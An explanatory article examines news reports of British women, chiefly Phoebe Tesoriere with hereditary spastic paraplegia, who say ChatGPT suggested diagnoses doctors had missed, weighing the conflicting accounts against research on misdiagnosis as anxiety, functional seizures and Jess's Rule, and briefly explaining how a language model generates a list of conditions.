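# British women who say ChatGPT helped find diagnoses doctors had missed

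## What the British cases were

In 2026 British news outlets reported on women whose doctors had said their physical symptoms were probably caused by anxiety. The women then asked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, what else the cause might be. Doctors later diagnosed them with serious illnesses, and the outlets gave ChatGPT much of the credit in their headlines. The best documented case by far is that of Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old former teacher from Cardiff. In August 2025 a genetic test showed that she had hereditary spastic paraplegia, a rare disorder that makes the legs progressively stiff and weak.

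Most people in Britain reach a specialist through a general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who is usually their first contact with the National Health Service (NHS). When a symptom has no obvious cause, a GP or hospital doctor works from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain it, and narrows the list through examination and tests. An odd walk in a young woman could come from an old hip problem, a damaged spinal cord, the after-effects of a seizure, a psychological cause or an inherited nerve disorder. Tesoriere heard almost all of these explanations over the years. In the more careful accounts of her story, ChatGPT suggested a possibility her doctors had not been pursuing, and the diagnosis then came through a GP and a genetic test. Some coverage merged these steps, making it seem that ChatGPT had made the diagnosis by itself.

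Asking a chatbot such a question is common. OpenAI says that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to *Woman diagnosed with rare condition using ChatGPT*, an account of the Tesoriere case on the digital health site mHealthSpot.

Tesoriere's illness, hereditary spastic paraplegia (HSP), is a family of disorders. Doctors distinguish a "pure" form, which mainly affects the legs, from "complicated" or "complex" forms, which also cause other neurological problems. Tesoriere has a complex form that affects all four limbs. Some patients need a wheelchair, while others have mild symptoms and need no aid, according to NHS Wales' *Spastic paraplegia, hereditary*, an information page for patients. The pure form does not usually shorten life, while the outlook for the complicated forms depends on the symptoms. The NHS does not know how many people have HSP, mHealthSpot reports,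 because doctors often mistake it for something else.

### Phoebe Tesoriere's history

Two accounts of her illness have been published, and both appear to come from her. Several websites ran the first in nearly the same words. *Teacher, 23, who thought she had anxiety is hospitalised* (Slavin, 2026) appeared on the entertainment site LADbible on 7 April. *Woman, 23, hospitalised after putting symptoms into ChatGPT* (Thomas, 2026), a more dramatic version, appeared a day later on LADbible's sister site Tyla. The Irish women's site Her.ie (2026) published the longest version on 13 April. All three sites use the same quotations, and LADbible and Tyla credit their pictures to the British news agency SWNS, so the articles count as one interview, not three confirmations. The second account, on mHealthSpot, has different quotations and some different facts, and does not name its source. Most of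 what follows combines details from Her.ie and mHealthSpot.

Tesoriere's left hip socket was missing, and surgeons rebuilt it with bone grafts. As a child she limped and had trouble with her balance, which doctors reasonably blamed on the hip. She was also hypermobile, meaning her joints bent further than normal, and she had physiotherapy and tests for dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination. At 15 she had an MRI scan of the hip. Long afterwards, a specialist told her that the scan already showed signs of her nerves deteriorating, but that doctors at the time would not have known to look for them. If the specialist was right, the disease was visible on the scan seven or eight years before anyone named it.

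At 19 she collapsed at work with a seizure. The two accounts differ on when anxiety first came up. mHealthSpot reports that doctors attributed the seizure to anxiety and entered that on her medical record, that this influenced her treatment for years, and that she was diagnosed with epilepsy in 2022. She told the site's source that she had never suffered from anxiety before and had been "a really happy, bubbly person". Her.ie reports that she was diagnosed with epilepsy in February 2022, after the collapse, and that anxiety came up later, when she went into hospital with suspected appendicitis and could not feel her legs. An MRI scan was clear, and she says she was then told she had "probably just got anxiety".

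Both accounts could be true if anxiety came up more than once, but they describe different mistakes. In one, a psychological explanation came before any neurological one and may have influenced everything that followed. In the other, doctors who already believed she had epilepsy looked for a physical cause of her numb legs, found nothing on the scan, and then attributed the numbness to anxiety.

By December 2024 she was struggling to walk, and doctors told her she had Todd's paralysis, a temporary weakness that can follow an epileptic seizure. This was plausible given the epilepsy on her record, but it depended on that earlier diagnosis being right. The next month she had a seizure at home, fell down the stairs and could not walk at all. Hospital staff presumed that she had injured her spinal cord. After two months of physiotherapy on the ward she could walk again, and she remembers people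 saying "this is unheard of". According to Her.ie, the apparent injury later turned out to be abnormalities caused by HSP.

In June 2025 her hair fell out in clumps. Doctors suggested that the cause was stress, and then that it was her epilepsy medication. She shaved off what remained around 8 June.

mHealthSpot dates the coma to July 2025. She had a seizure in her sleep, her partner Georgia could not wake her, and she lay unconscious in hospital for two or three days. When she came round, she says, a neurologist told her that anxiety and trauma were behind her condition, and that she had neither a spinal cord injury nor epilepsy, the two physical explanations her doctors had been working with. The hospital discharged her. All three sites that share the agency interview report that she also received a letter from the doctor, which said staff were to treat her as a mental health patient if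 she came back to hospital.

That was when she turned to ChatGPT. The symptoms she typed in, as Her.ie lists them, were:

- double incontinence (of bladder and bowel)
- loss of feeling below her belly button and elbows
- locked ankles
- reflexes that were either absent or exaggerated
- epilepsy
- hair loss
- inability to walk

The list she typed is more medical than most people could write about themselves. A patient generally knows that her reflexes are abnormal because a doctor has told her. The list drew on several years of examinations by doctors who had not diagnosed HSP. It also includes epilepsy, which the neurologist had just ruled out, and she doesn't mention the anxiety in any of the versions. It is unknown whether she described the childhood limp, her age or her family's medical history, any of which could have changed the reply.

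ChatGPT suggested HSP as a possibility. She told mHealthSpot's source that she "went back and forth" with her partner about whether to see a doctor, thinking "surely it can't be that". In the agency interview she sounds more certain, saying that she had all the symptoms, so surely someone should test her, and that the worst that could happen was a refusal. According to mHealthSpot, her GP agreed that HSP was a "plausible reason" for her symptoms and ordered genetic testing. The result came in August 2025.

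Doctors had blamed anxiety, and she called the diagnosis "such a bittersweet moment". Nothing can stop the disease from advancing, though her doctors hope to slow it. She wears splints on her arms at night to keep the use of them, catheterises herself six times a day, has physiotherapy once a week, and needs Georgia's help on the stairs at home. She has been looking into Botox injections that might help her walk. According to the agency copy, an infection with the bacterium MRSA when she was three days old caused the genetic mutation, a claim that seems inconsistent with calling the disease "hereditary".

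She told the agency that the diagnosis "explained everything". She may be right, but the genetic test that established she has HSP did not by itself establish that HSP caused every symptom on her list. The coverage does not state whether her doctors now regard the seizures as epilepsy after all, as part of HSP, or as something separate, and it quotes no doctor who connects the hair loss to HSP.

### Where the accounts differ

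Some of the disagreements between the reports are trivial and some change the meaning of the case.

| | Slavin | Thomas | Her.ie | mHealthSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the coma | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | Three days |
| Where anxiety first comes in | One of several wrong diagnoses, undated | A diagnosis from her GP | In hospital, after the epilepsy diagnosis and a clear MRI | After the seizure at 19, before the epilepsy diagnosis |
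| What ChatGPT returned | HSP | HSP, "instantly" | HSP "as an option" | Several conditions, HSP among them |
| Time from question to confirmation | "Months" | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The exact length of the coma doesn't affect the later story. A patient who loses consciousness one night and wakes two days later might call it either 48 hours or three days.

Whether ChatGPT returned one disease or several is much more important. Correctly naming one rare disease from seven symptoms is close to what a specialist does, while a list of several conditions is a rough differential diagnosis from which somebody still has to pick the right one. Thomas writes that the chatbot "instantly came back with a diagnosis". Slavin's version is nearly as strong, saying that the bot made a diagnosis that doctors had been failing to give. mHealthSpot says the bot returned several conditions. Her.ie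 gives both versions: near the top of the article the bot "pointed to" HSP, and further down HSP "came up as an option".

The list is the more likely of the two. mHealthSpot and the fullest of the agency versions both support it, though they use different quotations, and Tesoriere's own hesitation fits it better. So does the GP's reported reaction, since a doctor would use "plausible reason" for a possible diagnosis. But nobody has reported how many conditions ChatGPT listed, what the others were, or whether HSP came first or last. If it was sixth of eight, finding the diagnosis depended a good deal on Tesoriere recognising herself in the description.

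Slavin writes that confirmation came "months after" the chatbot's suggestion. In the same article, Tesoriere speaks of a "matter of weeks", but she is counting from when doctors told her it was anxiety. The list she typed included hair loss, which began in June 2025. Her.ie reports that she asked ChatGPT after she left hospital, and mHealthSpot dates the coma to July. The result came in August, so the gap between suggestion and confirmation cannot have been much more than two months and was probably less.

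The "four years" of misdiagnosis that nearly every version mentions is equally imprecise. February 2022 to August 2025 is three and a half years. Four years is about right if she first collapsed in 2021, which her age allows, or if the count continues until the story was published in April 2026. If her childhood limp was HSP from the beginning, the delay was far longer.

In Slavin's headline, a teacher is "hospitalised after distressing ChatGPT diagnosis", and in Thomas's headline and first sentence, she goes into hospital after typing in her symptoms. In the articles themselves, she has the coma and is discharged before she uses the chatbot. Anyone who read only the headline would think the chatbot had put her in hospital.

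Thomas also writes that Tesoriere felt "fobbed off by her GP" over the anxiety diagnosis. In the fuller accounts, the anxiety diagnoses came during a hospital admission and in a conversation with a neurologist. The only GP involvement they report is that a GP listened to her suggestion and ordered the test. A GP may have dismissed her earlier, but if the fuller accounts are right, Thomas has blamed general practice, which finally got her the answer.

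Reports of her present life also differ. Her.ie writes that she cannot return to work. mHealthSpot says only that she can no longer teach children with special educational needs, and that she is studying for a master's degree in psychology. Her sister Yasmin Tesoriere set up an online appeal for a specialised wheelchair, which had raised £4,780, and writes on its page that Phoebe is carrying on with her tutoring business. She has probably given up classroom teaching but still tutors, and the agency probably simplified this.

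### What rests on her word

None of these articles reproduces Tesoriere's conversation with ChatGPT, so the wording of her question, the date, the version of the program and the full reply are unknown. None prints her medical records, the letter about mental health treatment or the laboratory's report, and none names the gene in which the laboratory found the mutation. No reporter names or directly quotes the GP, the neurologist or the specialist who looked back at the old scan. The GP's "plausible reason" most likely comes from Tesoriere's memory of the appointment.

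This is no reason to think that she made anything up. Patients seldom have their records to hand when a journalist calls, and her story is detailed and, on its main points, the same in both accounts. But some parts of it are more reliable than others. A patient is unlikely to be mistaken about having had a genetic test or about which disease it found. She is less able to know why a doctor rejected a diagnosis, what the doctor considered but didn't mention, or exactly what a neurologist said to her when she had just come out of a coma. The claim that doctors missed the illness depends on these less reliable details.

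Only Cardiff and Vale University Health Board, the NHS body that runs the area's hospitals, is in a position to check Phoebe's account. Its spokesperson said the board was "sorry to hear about Phoebe's experience while in our care", acknowledged that she and her family had struggled to get a diagnosis, and invited her to contact its Concerns Team, but said it would be inappropriate to comment on an individual patient. This is a fairly standard expression of regret, though mHealthSpot calls it an apology, and it neither admits a mistake nor disputes her account. The board would not discuss a patient's care with the press in any case, so its silence on the details is not evidence for or against her account.

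mHealthSpot also quotes a local GP, Rebeccah Tomlinson, who makes no claim to have treated Tesoriere. Tomlinson said that it was difficult for GPs to know everything, and that they should be "open and receptive" when patients bring them something from an AI program. To Tomlinson such tools are a starting point for a conversation with a doctor. That is close to how Tesoriere used hers.

The story lost qualifications as it spread. By 10 April it had an entry in the register of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026), the OECD entry, is AI-generated text. It classes the case as an "AI incident", a label one would expect to be used for harm, because using ChatGPT "directly led to a positive health outcome". The word "directly" omits the part played by the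 GP and the laboratory. The entry is evidence only that the press covered the story.

Freya Bogdanovic, an intern at the British policy group Policy Connect, cited the case in a 2026 article about AI in the NHS. She wrote that ChatGPT "diagnosed a young Welsh woman", who then received "the treatment which she needed". Tesoriere herself said "There is no treatment". She has physiotherapy, splints and a reason for her symptoms, which are worth having, but readers of the article would think she had recovered. Later that year, the Brazilian newspaper Tribuna de Minas ran what looks like the same story. Its headline, *Após ser diagnosticada com ansiedade, depressão e epilepsia, mulher recorre à IA*, includes depression among the wrong diagnoses, though none of the April reports mentions it.

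### Other British cases

Poppy Guy also appears in the 2026 coverage, but her case cannot serve as evidence without a documented account of her symptoms, her doctors' findings or a confirming test.

Two more British patients have made similar headlines. Neither story, as reported, involves an anxiety diagnosis, and the chatbot seems to have played a different role in both.

One case is Pippa, a childcare worker and student described in FOX 41 Yakima's *ChatGPT helped this woman figure out she had cancer*. She saw her GP in April 2025 about a recurring chest infection, and the GP noticed that the left side of her neck looked wrong. An ultrasound in June found a lump on her thyroid. It swelled to the size of a golf ball and became so painful that she went to an emergency department, where she says she was told it was "probably nothing". A biopsy was inconclusive, and doctors told her the lump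 had to be removed within two weeks. She consulted ChatGPT before they confirmed that it was cancer.

Only Pippa's dismissal in the emergency department resembles Tesoriere's experience. Otherwise, her doctors were already investigating. A GP had spotted the swelling, a scan had found the lump, and surgeons wanted it removed quickly. By then Pippa suspected cancer herself. She called her care amazing but complained that her results had reached her too early, which left her waiting for an explanation. ChatGPT gave her one while she waited, and she said "it was the only thing that answered my questions".

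The other patient, Callan Isles, is a 17-year-old boy from Cirencester in Gloucestershire. He went to his local clinic when what seemed to be a cold got worse. He did not improve, and then he suddenly lost strength in his arms and legs and his feet turned blue. *Go to the emergency room now* (2025), a summary by the South Korean newspaper Financial News of a story in the British tabloid The Sun, credits ChatGPT with accurately diagnosing a rare neurological disorder and saving his life. The account is at least third-hand. If its headline is a fair guide, ChatGPT helped him most by telling him to go to hospital at once, whereas Tesoriere had already been in hospital several times and needed a doctor who would test for the right disease.

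## How physical illness comes to be recorded as anxiety

Anxiety is often a sensible first guess. It is common and has physical symptoms, and a doctor who suspects it in a young adult with a racing heart and tingling hands will usually be right. But a physical illness can be missed when the guess is recorded as a diagnosis and nobody reconsiders it. Research on seizures, rare diseases and autoimmune disease shows how this happens and gives some idea of how often.

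### From first guess to fixed label

Anxiety can cause breathlessness, dizziness, pins and needles, exhaustion and poor sleep, and many physical diseases start with similar symptoms. Lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis often begin with tiredness, aching muscles or a rash that comes and goes, as Ellery notes in *1 in 3 women with an autoimmune disease* (2026). HSP can begin with stumbling on uneven ground, stiff legs and an urgent need to urinate. NHS Wales lists epilepsy as a symptom of the complex form of HSP, so Tesoriere's seizures may have had the same cause as her limp.

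When several explanations fit, doctors start with the common ones. Women are almost twice as likely as men to suffer from anxiety, a University of Cambridge researcher reported for the World Economic Forum (2016). A disease counts as rare in Europe if fewer than five people in 10,000 have it, so a GP who never considered one particular rare disease would hardly ever be wrong. But there are more than 6,000 rare diseases. Together they affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the population, according to *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024). A practice with 10,000 patients should therefore have at least 350 with a rare disease, and its GPs will never have seen most of those diseases.

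The estimated base rate for anxiety (how common it is before anyone examines the patient) may be too high. Manohar, Johnson and Krishnan, writing for the American Medical Women's Association, are concerned that doctors too readily diagnose anxiety and depression in women whose symptoms overlap with thyroid or autoimmune disease. If so, some women are wrongly counted in the anxiety statistics, and the inflated figures make further misdiagnoses seem reasonable.

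Anchoring means holding on to a first explanation and giving later evidence too little weight. Popular Science's *She had a textbook medical condition, but it went undiagnosed* gives the example of a woman called Mae, who had severe headaches in a regular pattern, with a watering eye and a drooping eyelid on one side. These symptoms are typical of cluster headache, and her husband, then a medical student, suggested that she log the attacks in a spreadsheet. She says her doctors heard the word "headache" and decided that she had hormonal migraines. Cluster headache is rarer than migraine, and rarer in women than in men, so migraine was the more likely explanation before anyone looked at the details, but the drooping eyelid should have made her doctors reconsider. She waited more than a year for the right diagnosis.

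Doctors who have settled on an explanation tend to stop looking for others, which textbooks call premature closure. In *Three strikes, then we rethink*, Goldie (2026), a retired GP, describes a case where this nearly happened. He saw a young man with unexplained fatigue, ordered tests, found them normal and reassured him. When the patient came back still tired, Goldie could easily have written "stress", but he admitted that he could find no cause, and they agreed on a referral.

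Once anxiety is in the notes, other doctors start from that explanation. Diagnostic overshadowing means attributing new physical symptoms to a mental health label, or to some other condition, already on the patient's record. *A service evaluation of the recognition, care and management of functional seizures*, a 2026 study of one UK ambulance service, reports what crews say they consider when deciding whether a seizure is epileptic: earlier diagnoses, the absence of an epilepsy diagnosis, any history of emotional triggers, and GP notes if they can get them. This works well when the record is right, but a crew relying on a wrong record will probably repeat the error and add an entry that looks like independent confirmation. The letter Tesoriere says she received, about treating her as a mental health patient if she returned, could have led staff to repeat the error at every later visit.

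A physical diagnosis can also lead doctors to overlook another illness. Tesoriere's doctors attributed her limp to her hip and her weak legs to epilepsy, and the coverage does not indicate that any of them asked whether one disease could cause both.

Clear test results are often the last step before a physical illness is recorded as anxiety. But a test can rule out only what it can detect. An MRI scan can find a tumour or a crushed spinal cord, and sometimes the damage done by a genetic disease, but not the faulty gene. When Tesoriere could not feel her legs, a clear scan made some causes much less likely but did not change the likelihood of others. To diagnose anxiety at that point, a doctor has to assume that the remaining physical causes are not worth testing for.

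A genetic test is key to diagnosing many rare diseases, but 23% of the patients and relatives whom Faye and colleagues surveyed had found health professionals reluctant to order one or too poorly informed to do so. Of 781 patients who had a genetic test despite their doctors' hesitation, 90% turned out to have a genetic disease. That figure was almost bound to be high, because everyone in the analysis had a confirmed rare disease and most rare diseases are genetic. The proportion must be far lower among all patients whose doctors hesitate.

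### Telling epileptic from functional seizures

Of the symptoms in Tesoriere's history, seizures are the one for which a psychological explanation is most often correct and also hardest to check. Functional seizures are real and involuntary, but they lack the abnormal electrical activity in the brain that defines epilepsy. Older papers call them psychogenic, dissociative or non-epileptic. Psychological factors probably play a part, but the newer name does not imply a cause, as *Epidemiology of Functional Seizures Among Adults Treated at a University Hospital* explains. A doctor who tells a patient that her functional seizure was "anxiety" is therefore naming a cause that the diagnosis does not establish.

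Doctors first ask what the patient felt before the seizure, what witnesses saw and how long she took to recover. Ambulance crews also check whether her eyes are open, whether she has bitten her tongue or wet herself, and whether the shaking rises and falls in intensity. Closed eyes, an arched back and a long attack that varies in intensity suggest a functional seizure, while short attacks that look the same each time and come at night suggest frontal lobe epilepsy. None of these signs is decisive, and witnesses' descriptions of seizures are unreliable.

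An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A routine EEG usually takes place between attacks, when a person with epilepsy may have a normal trace. The best test is video-EEG, in which staff film the patient and record the EEG continuously, often over several days in hospital, until a typical attack occurs. They can then compare what the body and the brain were doing during the attack. Where this is not possible, doctors can call functional seizures "probable" based on the history, how the attacks look and a routine EEG, according to *Improving care for patients with functional neurological symptom disorder (FND)*, guidance for front-line staff from October 2026. A higher grade, "clinically established", requires an EEG recording of a typical attack and a separate video of one.

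Mistaking functional seizures for epilepsy is the more common error. Studies of people diagnosed with epilepsy have found that between 2% and 71% did not have it, a range that mostly reflects which patients each study looked at. In specialist monitoring units, 20% to 40% of adults whose epilepsy seemed to resist drugs had functional seizures, and reaching that diagnosis can take up to seven years, according to *Semiological differences of functional seizures between pediatrics and adults*.

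Dudley, Marquez and colleagues (2024), in *Functional seizures and their mimics*, looked for the opposite error, in which doctors mistake another condition for functional seizures. This is closer to what Tesoriere describes. They reviewed 444 video-EEG recordings of patients' usual attacks, made at the Chalfont Centre for Epilepsy in England between 2019 and 2022. In 21 cases (4.7%), doctors had believed the seizures were functional, but the recording led to a diagnosis of epilepsy or, in one patient, a probable movement disorder. Another centre had found a rate of 3.3%.

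The 4.7% is a share of all 444 people, including those who arrived with a diagnosis of epilepsy or with no clear diagnosis, so it understates how often a functional label was wrong. If half of the 444 had come with a functional label, 21 errors would mean that roughly one such label in ten was mistaken. But doctors send their hardest cases to a centre like Chalfont, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower.

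In eight of the 21 cases, patients had frontal lobe seizures, which can involve bizarre thrashing and may produce no visible change on a scalp EEG, so both the movements and the normal trace had misled doctors. Five patients had brief epileptic seizures that set off longer functional ones, and witnesses had noticed only the functional ones. Two had an old diagnosis of epilepsy that their current doctors gave little weight because recent recordings had captured only functional attacks. When staff withdrew their medication, epileptic seizures appeared as well. One patient had both kinds of seizure and could not tell them apart by how they felt.

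It is fairly common to have both epilepsy and functional seizures. Dudley and colleagues cite a figure of about 22% for epilepsy among people with functional seizures, and the 2026 guidance puts the overlap at between 5% and 20%. So a doctor who correctly identifies one attack as functional can still be wrong to rule out epilepsy.

Tesoriere says the seizure before her coma happened while she was asleep. Seizures that begin while the EEG shows real sleep are almost always epileptic. But people with functional seizures also often report attacks from sleep, and recordings show that they were awake when the attack began. Without such a recording, her account could support either epilepsy or functional seizures.

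### When the psychological explanation is right

When doctors find no disease behind a patient's symptoms, they have usually not missed a rare one. The best British evidence comes from Scottish neurology clinics, where 36 of the country's 38 consultant neurologists helped to assess 3,781 new patients between 2002 and 2004. The neurologists judged that disease explained the symptoms only "somewhat" or "not at all" in 1,144 of them, nearly a third. When the researchers checked with these patients' GPs about 19 months later, four of the patients (0.4%) had an unexpected disease that better explained their original symptoms.

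*The misdiagnosis of functional disorders as other neurological conditions* (Walzl, Carson and Stone, 2019) then checked the other group, 2,378 patients whose symptoms the neurologists had attributed to disease. Ten (0.4%) turned out to have a functional or psychological condition instead, and another 38 (1.6%) had a different disease from the one first diagnosed. The neurologists were thus more likely to name the wrong physical disease than to miss a functional disorder, and Tesoriere's presumed spinal cord injury would be an error of the more common kind.

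These rates are probably too low. The researchers relied on GPs' answers and did not re-examine the patients, and a GP with no reason to doubt a diagnosis would not have reported a mistake. Nineteen months is also a short follow-up for a slow disease. If Tesoriere had entered such a study when she received her epilepsy diagnosis in February 2022, it would have ended almost two years before her genetic test, and the researchers would have counted her doctors as correct. A review of studies since 1970 found a rate ten times the Scottish figure, but even then only 4% of functional diagnoses turned out to be neurological disease.

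A sound functional diagnosis needs more than normal test results. Walzl and colleagues argue that doctors should base it on positive signs, which are findings typical of a functional disorder. In one of these, Hoover's sign, a patient with a weak leg cannot press her heel down when asked, but does so involuntarily when she lifts the other leg against resistance. Her leg has the strength, but she has trouble using it deliberately. Anxiety diagnosed from a clear scan alone, as Tesoriere describes, is a guess at the cause after the scan has found nothing, rather than a functional diagnosis in this sense.

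The distinction matters because a correct functional diagnosis helps people. In one randomised trial, physiotherapy designed for functional movement problems improved patients' mobility, and the gain remained after six months. A small pilot trial found that cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, helped with functional seizures. Patients wrongly given a physical diagnosis miss these treatments and may come to serious harm. In one study of 288 people with functional seizures, 53% were taking epilepsy drugs although only 11% also had epilepsy. *Iatrogenic harm in functional neurological disorder* describes another study, in which staff put breathing tubes into 15% of 80 people admitted through an emergency department with functional seizures and no epilepsy. A doctor who suspects a functional cause but delays saying so for fear of seeming dismissive can also harm the patient.

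### Whether it happens more often to women

Several large studies have found that women get diagnoses later than men. They measure different things, and the largest provides the least evidence about doctors' mistakes.

*Population-wide analysis of differences in disease progression patterns in men and women* (Westergaard, Moseley and colleagues, 2019) used Danish hospital registry data on 6.9 million patients from 1994 to 2015 to compare the ages at which men and women first received each of 1,369 diagnoses. The average ages differed for more than 960 of these, and in most cases women were older. The World Economic Forum (2019), reporting on the study, said that doctors had diagnosed 770 types of disease later in women, by an average of about four years.

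The study did not measure how long women wait for a diagnosis, so the four-year gap does not show that they wait four years longer. It had no dates for when symptoms began and no records of GP visits, and the researchers warn against confusing age at diagnosis with age at onset. Some diseases may start later in women, perhaps because oestrogen protects them for a time. Women also live longer, so more of them are alive to receive a diagnosis at 85, which raises their average age at diagnosis even if doctors cause no delay. According to the World Economic Forum article, women received cancer diagnoses 2.5 years later than men, but the paper lists cancers among the few exceptions to the general pattern.

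In 2022 Faye and colleagues asked people with rare diseases and their families when symptoms began and when a doctor confirmed the diagnosis. Across 6,507 answers from 41 European countries, the average gap was 4.7 years, and only about five months of that passed before the patient first saw a doctor.

| Group | Average years to diagnosis | Median years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Women and girls | 5.4 | 1.0 |
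| Men and boys | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Symptoms began at age 2–9 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Symptoms began at age 10–19 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
| Symptoms began at 50 or later | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| At least one misdiagnosis | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| No misdiagnosis | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority of patients wait for decades. The median wait was about a year for women and about seven months for men. After the researchers adjusted for age at onset, country, type of disease and other factors, women's odds of being in a slower group were 1.22 times men's (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.4). Most of this difference arose after the patient had reached a doctor. Age at onset mattered far more than sex, as people whose symptoms began in their teens had nearly five times the odds of those whose symptoms began at 50 or later. If Tesoriere's childhood limp was HSP, her age probably delayed the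 diagnosis more than her sex did.

The survey has weaknesses that its authors partly acknowledge. They recruited through patient groups, social media and Facebook advertisements, 70% of the patients were female, and dates were recalled from memory. The analysis excluded people still waiting for a diagnosis. "Misdiagnosis", which 73% reported, covered everything from a wrong physical disease to symptoms that doctors neglected or considered psychological, so the figure doesn't show how often illness was misdiagnosed as anxiety. Still, *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, a 2025 study from southern Italy, also found that women waited longer, though its overall average delay was shorter, at 3.4 years. The British evidence comes mostly from interviews. *Evidence of inequities experienced by the rare disease community*, a 2025 review, found four UK studies in which women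 described dismissive attitudes. Some were told that their symptoms were normal for menstruation. In one study, the dismissed concern was about a child's illness and was attributed to mental ill health.

The study that comes closest to showing how physical illness is recorded as anxiety appeared in October 2026. University of Cambridge researchers asked 6,607 people with autoimmune diseases, in many countries, what doctors had first told them. About one in three women said a doctor had told them their symptoms were psychological, Ellery reports, and for some diseases more than half did. Women were more likely than men to have been told this and waited longer for the right diagnosis, according to Healthcare Today's *Female patients with autoimmune diseases face longer diagnostic delays* (2026).

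One in three women with an autoimmune disease may have been told that it was in her mind, but far fewer than one in three women who are told this have an autoimmune disease. Suppose that 10,000 women see their GPs with symptoms that could be anxiety, and that 50 of them have a serious disease. If doctors correctly diagnose anxiety in the other 9,950 and wrongly diagnose it in a third of the 50, about 17 of nearly 10,000 anxiety diagnoses are wrong, or fewer than one in 500. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar for any condition that is rare among patients with such symptoms. A woman with a missed disease can therefore be right that doctors dismiss patients like her, even though her doctor is also right that an anxiety diagnosis is nearly always correct.

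Endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, is the usual example of women waiting a long time for a diagnosis. Femtech World's *The Unseen Crisis in Women's Health* gives an average of seven to ten years but doesn't name a study or a country, so the figure can't be treated as British. The Women's Organisation's *The gender health gap* reports that 56% of women in the UK felt health professionals had ignored or dismissed their pain. That figure covers all conditions and doesn't measure how long diagnosis took.

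The most striking statistic in the coverage of Tesoriere has no traceable source. Slavin writes that "some studies" show men to be 66% less likely than women to be misdiagnosed. Femtech World has it the other way round, with women 66% more likely, and credits "recent research". Neither names a study. The two versions are not even the same claim:

- If women are 66% more likely to get a wrong diagnosis, men are about 40% less likely.
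- If men are 66% less likely, women get wrong diagnoses almost three times as often, which is 194% more.

Somebody probably reversed the comparison without recalculating the figure. Without the original study, readers can't know which disease or country it covered, or how it defined a misdiagnosis. None of the larger studies supports a gap that size across medicine, so the figure is best ignored.

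### British general practice and Jess's Rule

A British GP appointment typically lasts about ten minutes, which is enough for one problem, so a patient with seven symptoms will often raise them one or two at a time, with different people. Tesoriere saw GPs, physiotherapists, emergency staff and neurologists over many years. When clinicians don't have a patient's earlier notes, each sees a small part of the illness, and a short label such as "anxiety" is passed on more easily than the doubts of the doctor who wrote it. One of the Scottish patients, a 16-year-old boy, was diagnosed with an epileptic seizure based on an emergency department's account. A witness later described the attack properly, and it turned out to be functional.

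In September 2025 the government and NHS England introduced Jess's Rule, which asks GP teams in England to think again when a patient comes three times with the same or worsening symptoms. It is named after Jessica Brady, who died of cancer in December 2020, aged 27. She had 20 appointments with her GP practice in the five months before her death, none of which led to the diagnosis. She paid for a private referral, and died three weeks after doctors found that the cancer had spread, according to NHS England's *Implementation of Jess's Rule* (2025).

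The rule has three parts, which NHS England's *Jess's Rule* calls reflect, review and rethink. The GP goes back over what the patient has said, and sees her in person if earlier appointments were by phone or online. The GP then looks for warning signs, whatever the patient's age or background, and may ask a colleague for a view. If doubt remains, the GP orders tests or refers her to a specialist. The rule directly counters anchoring and premature closure by setting a point at which the doctor has to reconsider the cause of her symptoms. It should also help with overshadowing if the GP is willing to doubt what is already in the notes.

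In January 2026 the campaign sent posters to all 6,170 GP practices in England, according to a Guardian report reproduced by Patient Safety Learning (2026). Many GPs were unimpressed. Kaffash, in *Do ministers understand what GPs do?*, an editorial in the GP magazine Pulse, questioned whether ministers understood the job at all. A reader commenting in Pulse thought the rule was "normal good clinical practice" but would never apply, because other staff now see so many patients that anyone would be lucky to get three appointments with a GP for the same problem. The reader has a point about continuity, although NHS England addressed the rule to whole GP teams and asks them to offer continuing care from then on. NHS England says that many teams already work this way and that the rule needs no extra training, which makes it easy to adopt but also makes it hard to see how much it could change.

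Nobody appears to have measured whether the rule has led to earlier diagnoses. The closest evidence comes from *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, an October 2026 report of a randomised trial in UK general practice of software that guides clinicians through muscle and joint problems. In the practices without the software, one of the most common failings was that patients came back and the clinician recorded no change of plan. The researchers did not see this in consultations that used the software. A prompt during the appointment may therefore prevent repeat visits without a rethink, but a poster on the wall is a much weaker prompt than software on the doctor's screen.

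Jess's Rule would not have helped Tesoriere. It began a month after her genetic result, and it applies in England, while she lives in Wales. It also covers only general practice, and her anxiety diagnoses seem to have come from hospital doctors.

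## How a chatbot turns symptoms into a list of possible conditions

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. When Tesoriere typed in her symptoms, the model used those predictions to write a reply rather than looking the symptoms up in a table of diseases. In medical writing, a list of diagnoses often follows a description of symptoms, so such a list is a likely continuation.

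### From typed words to a list

The program first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a long row of numbers. The model then puts these numbers through many layers of calculation, and each layer changes a token's numbers depending on the other tokens in the message. "Loss" therefore ends up with different numbers in "hair loss" than in "loss of feeling". This lets the model work from all the symptoms together, so stiff legs affect the reply differently if the message also mentions incontinence.

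The result is a probability for every token that could come next. If the reply so far reads "Possible causes include", the model might give a 30% probability to the first token of "multiple sclerosis", 8% to the first token of "hereditary spastic paraplegia" and almost none to the first token of "chickenpox" (these numbers are invented). The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the reply and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It repeats this hundreds of times for an ordinary answer. Because the choice is partly random, the same message can produce a somewhat different list if it is sent again.

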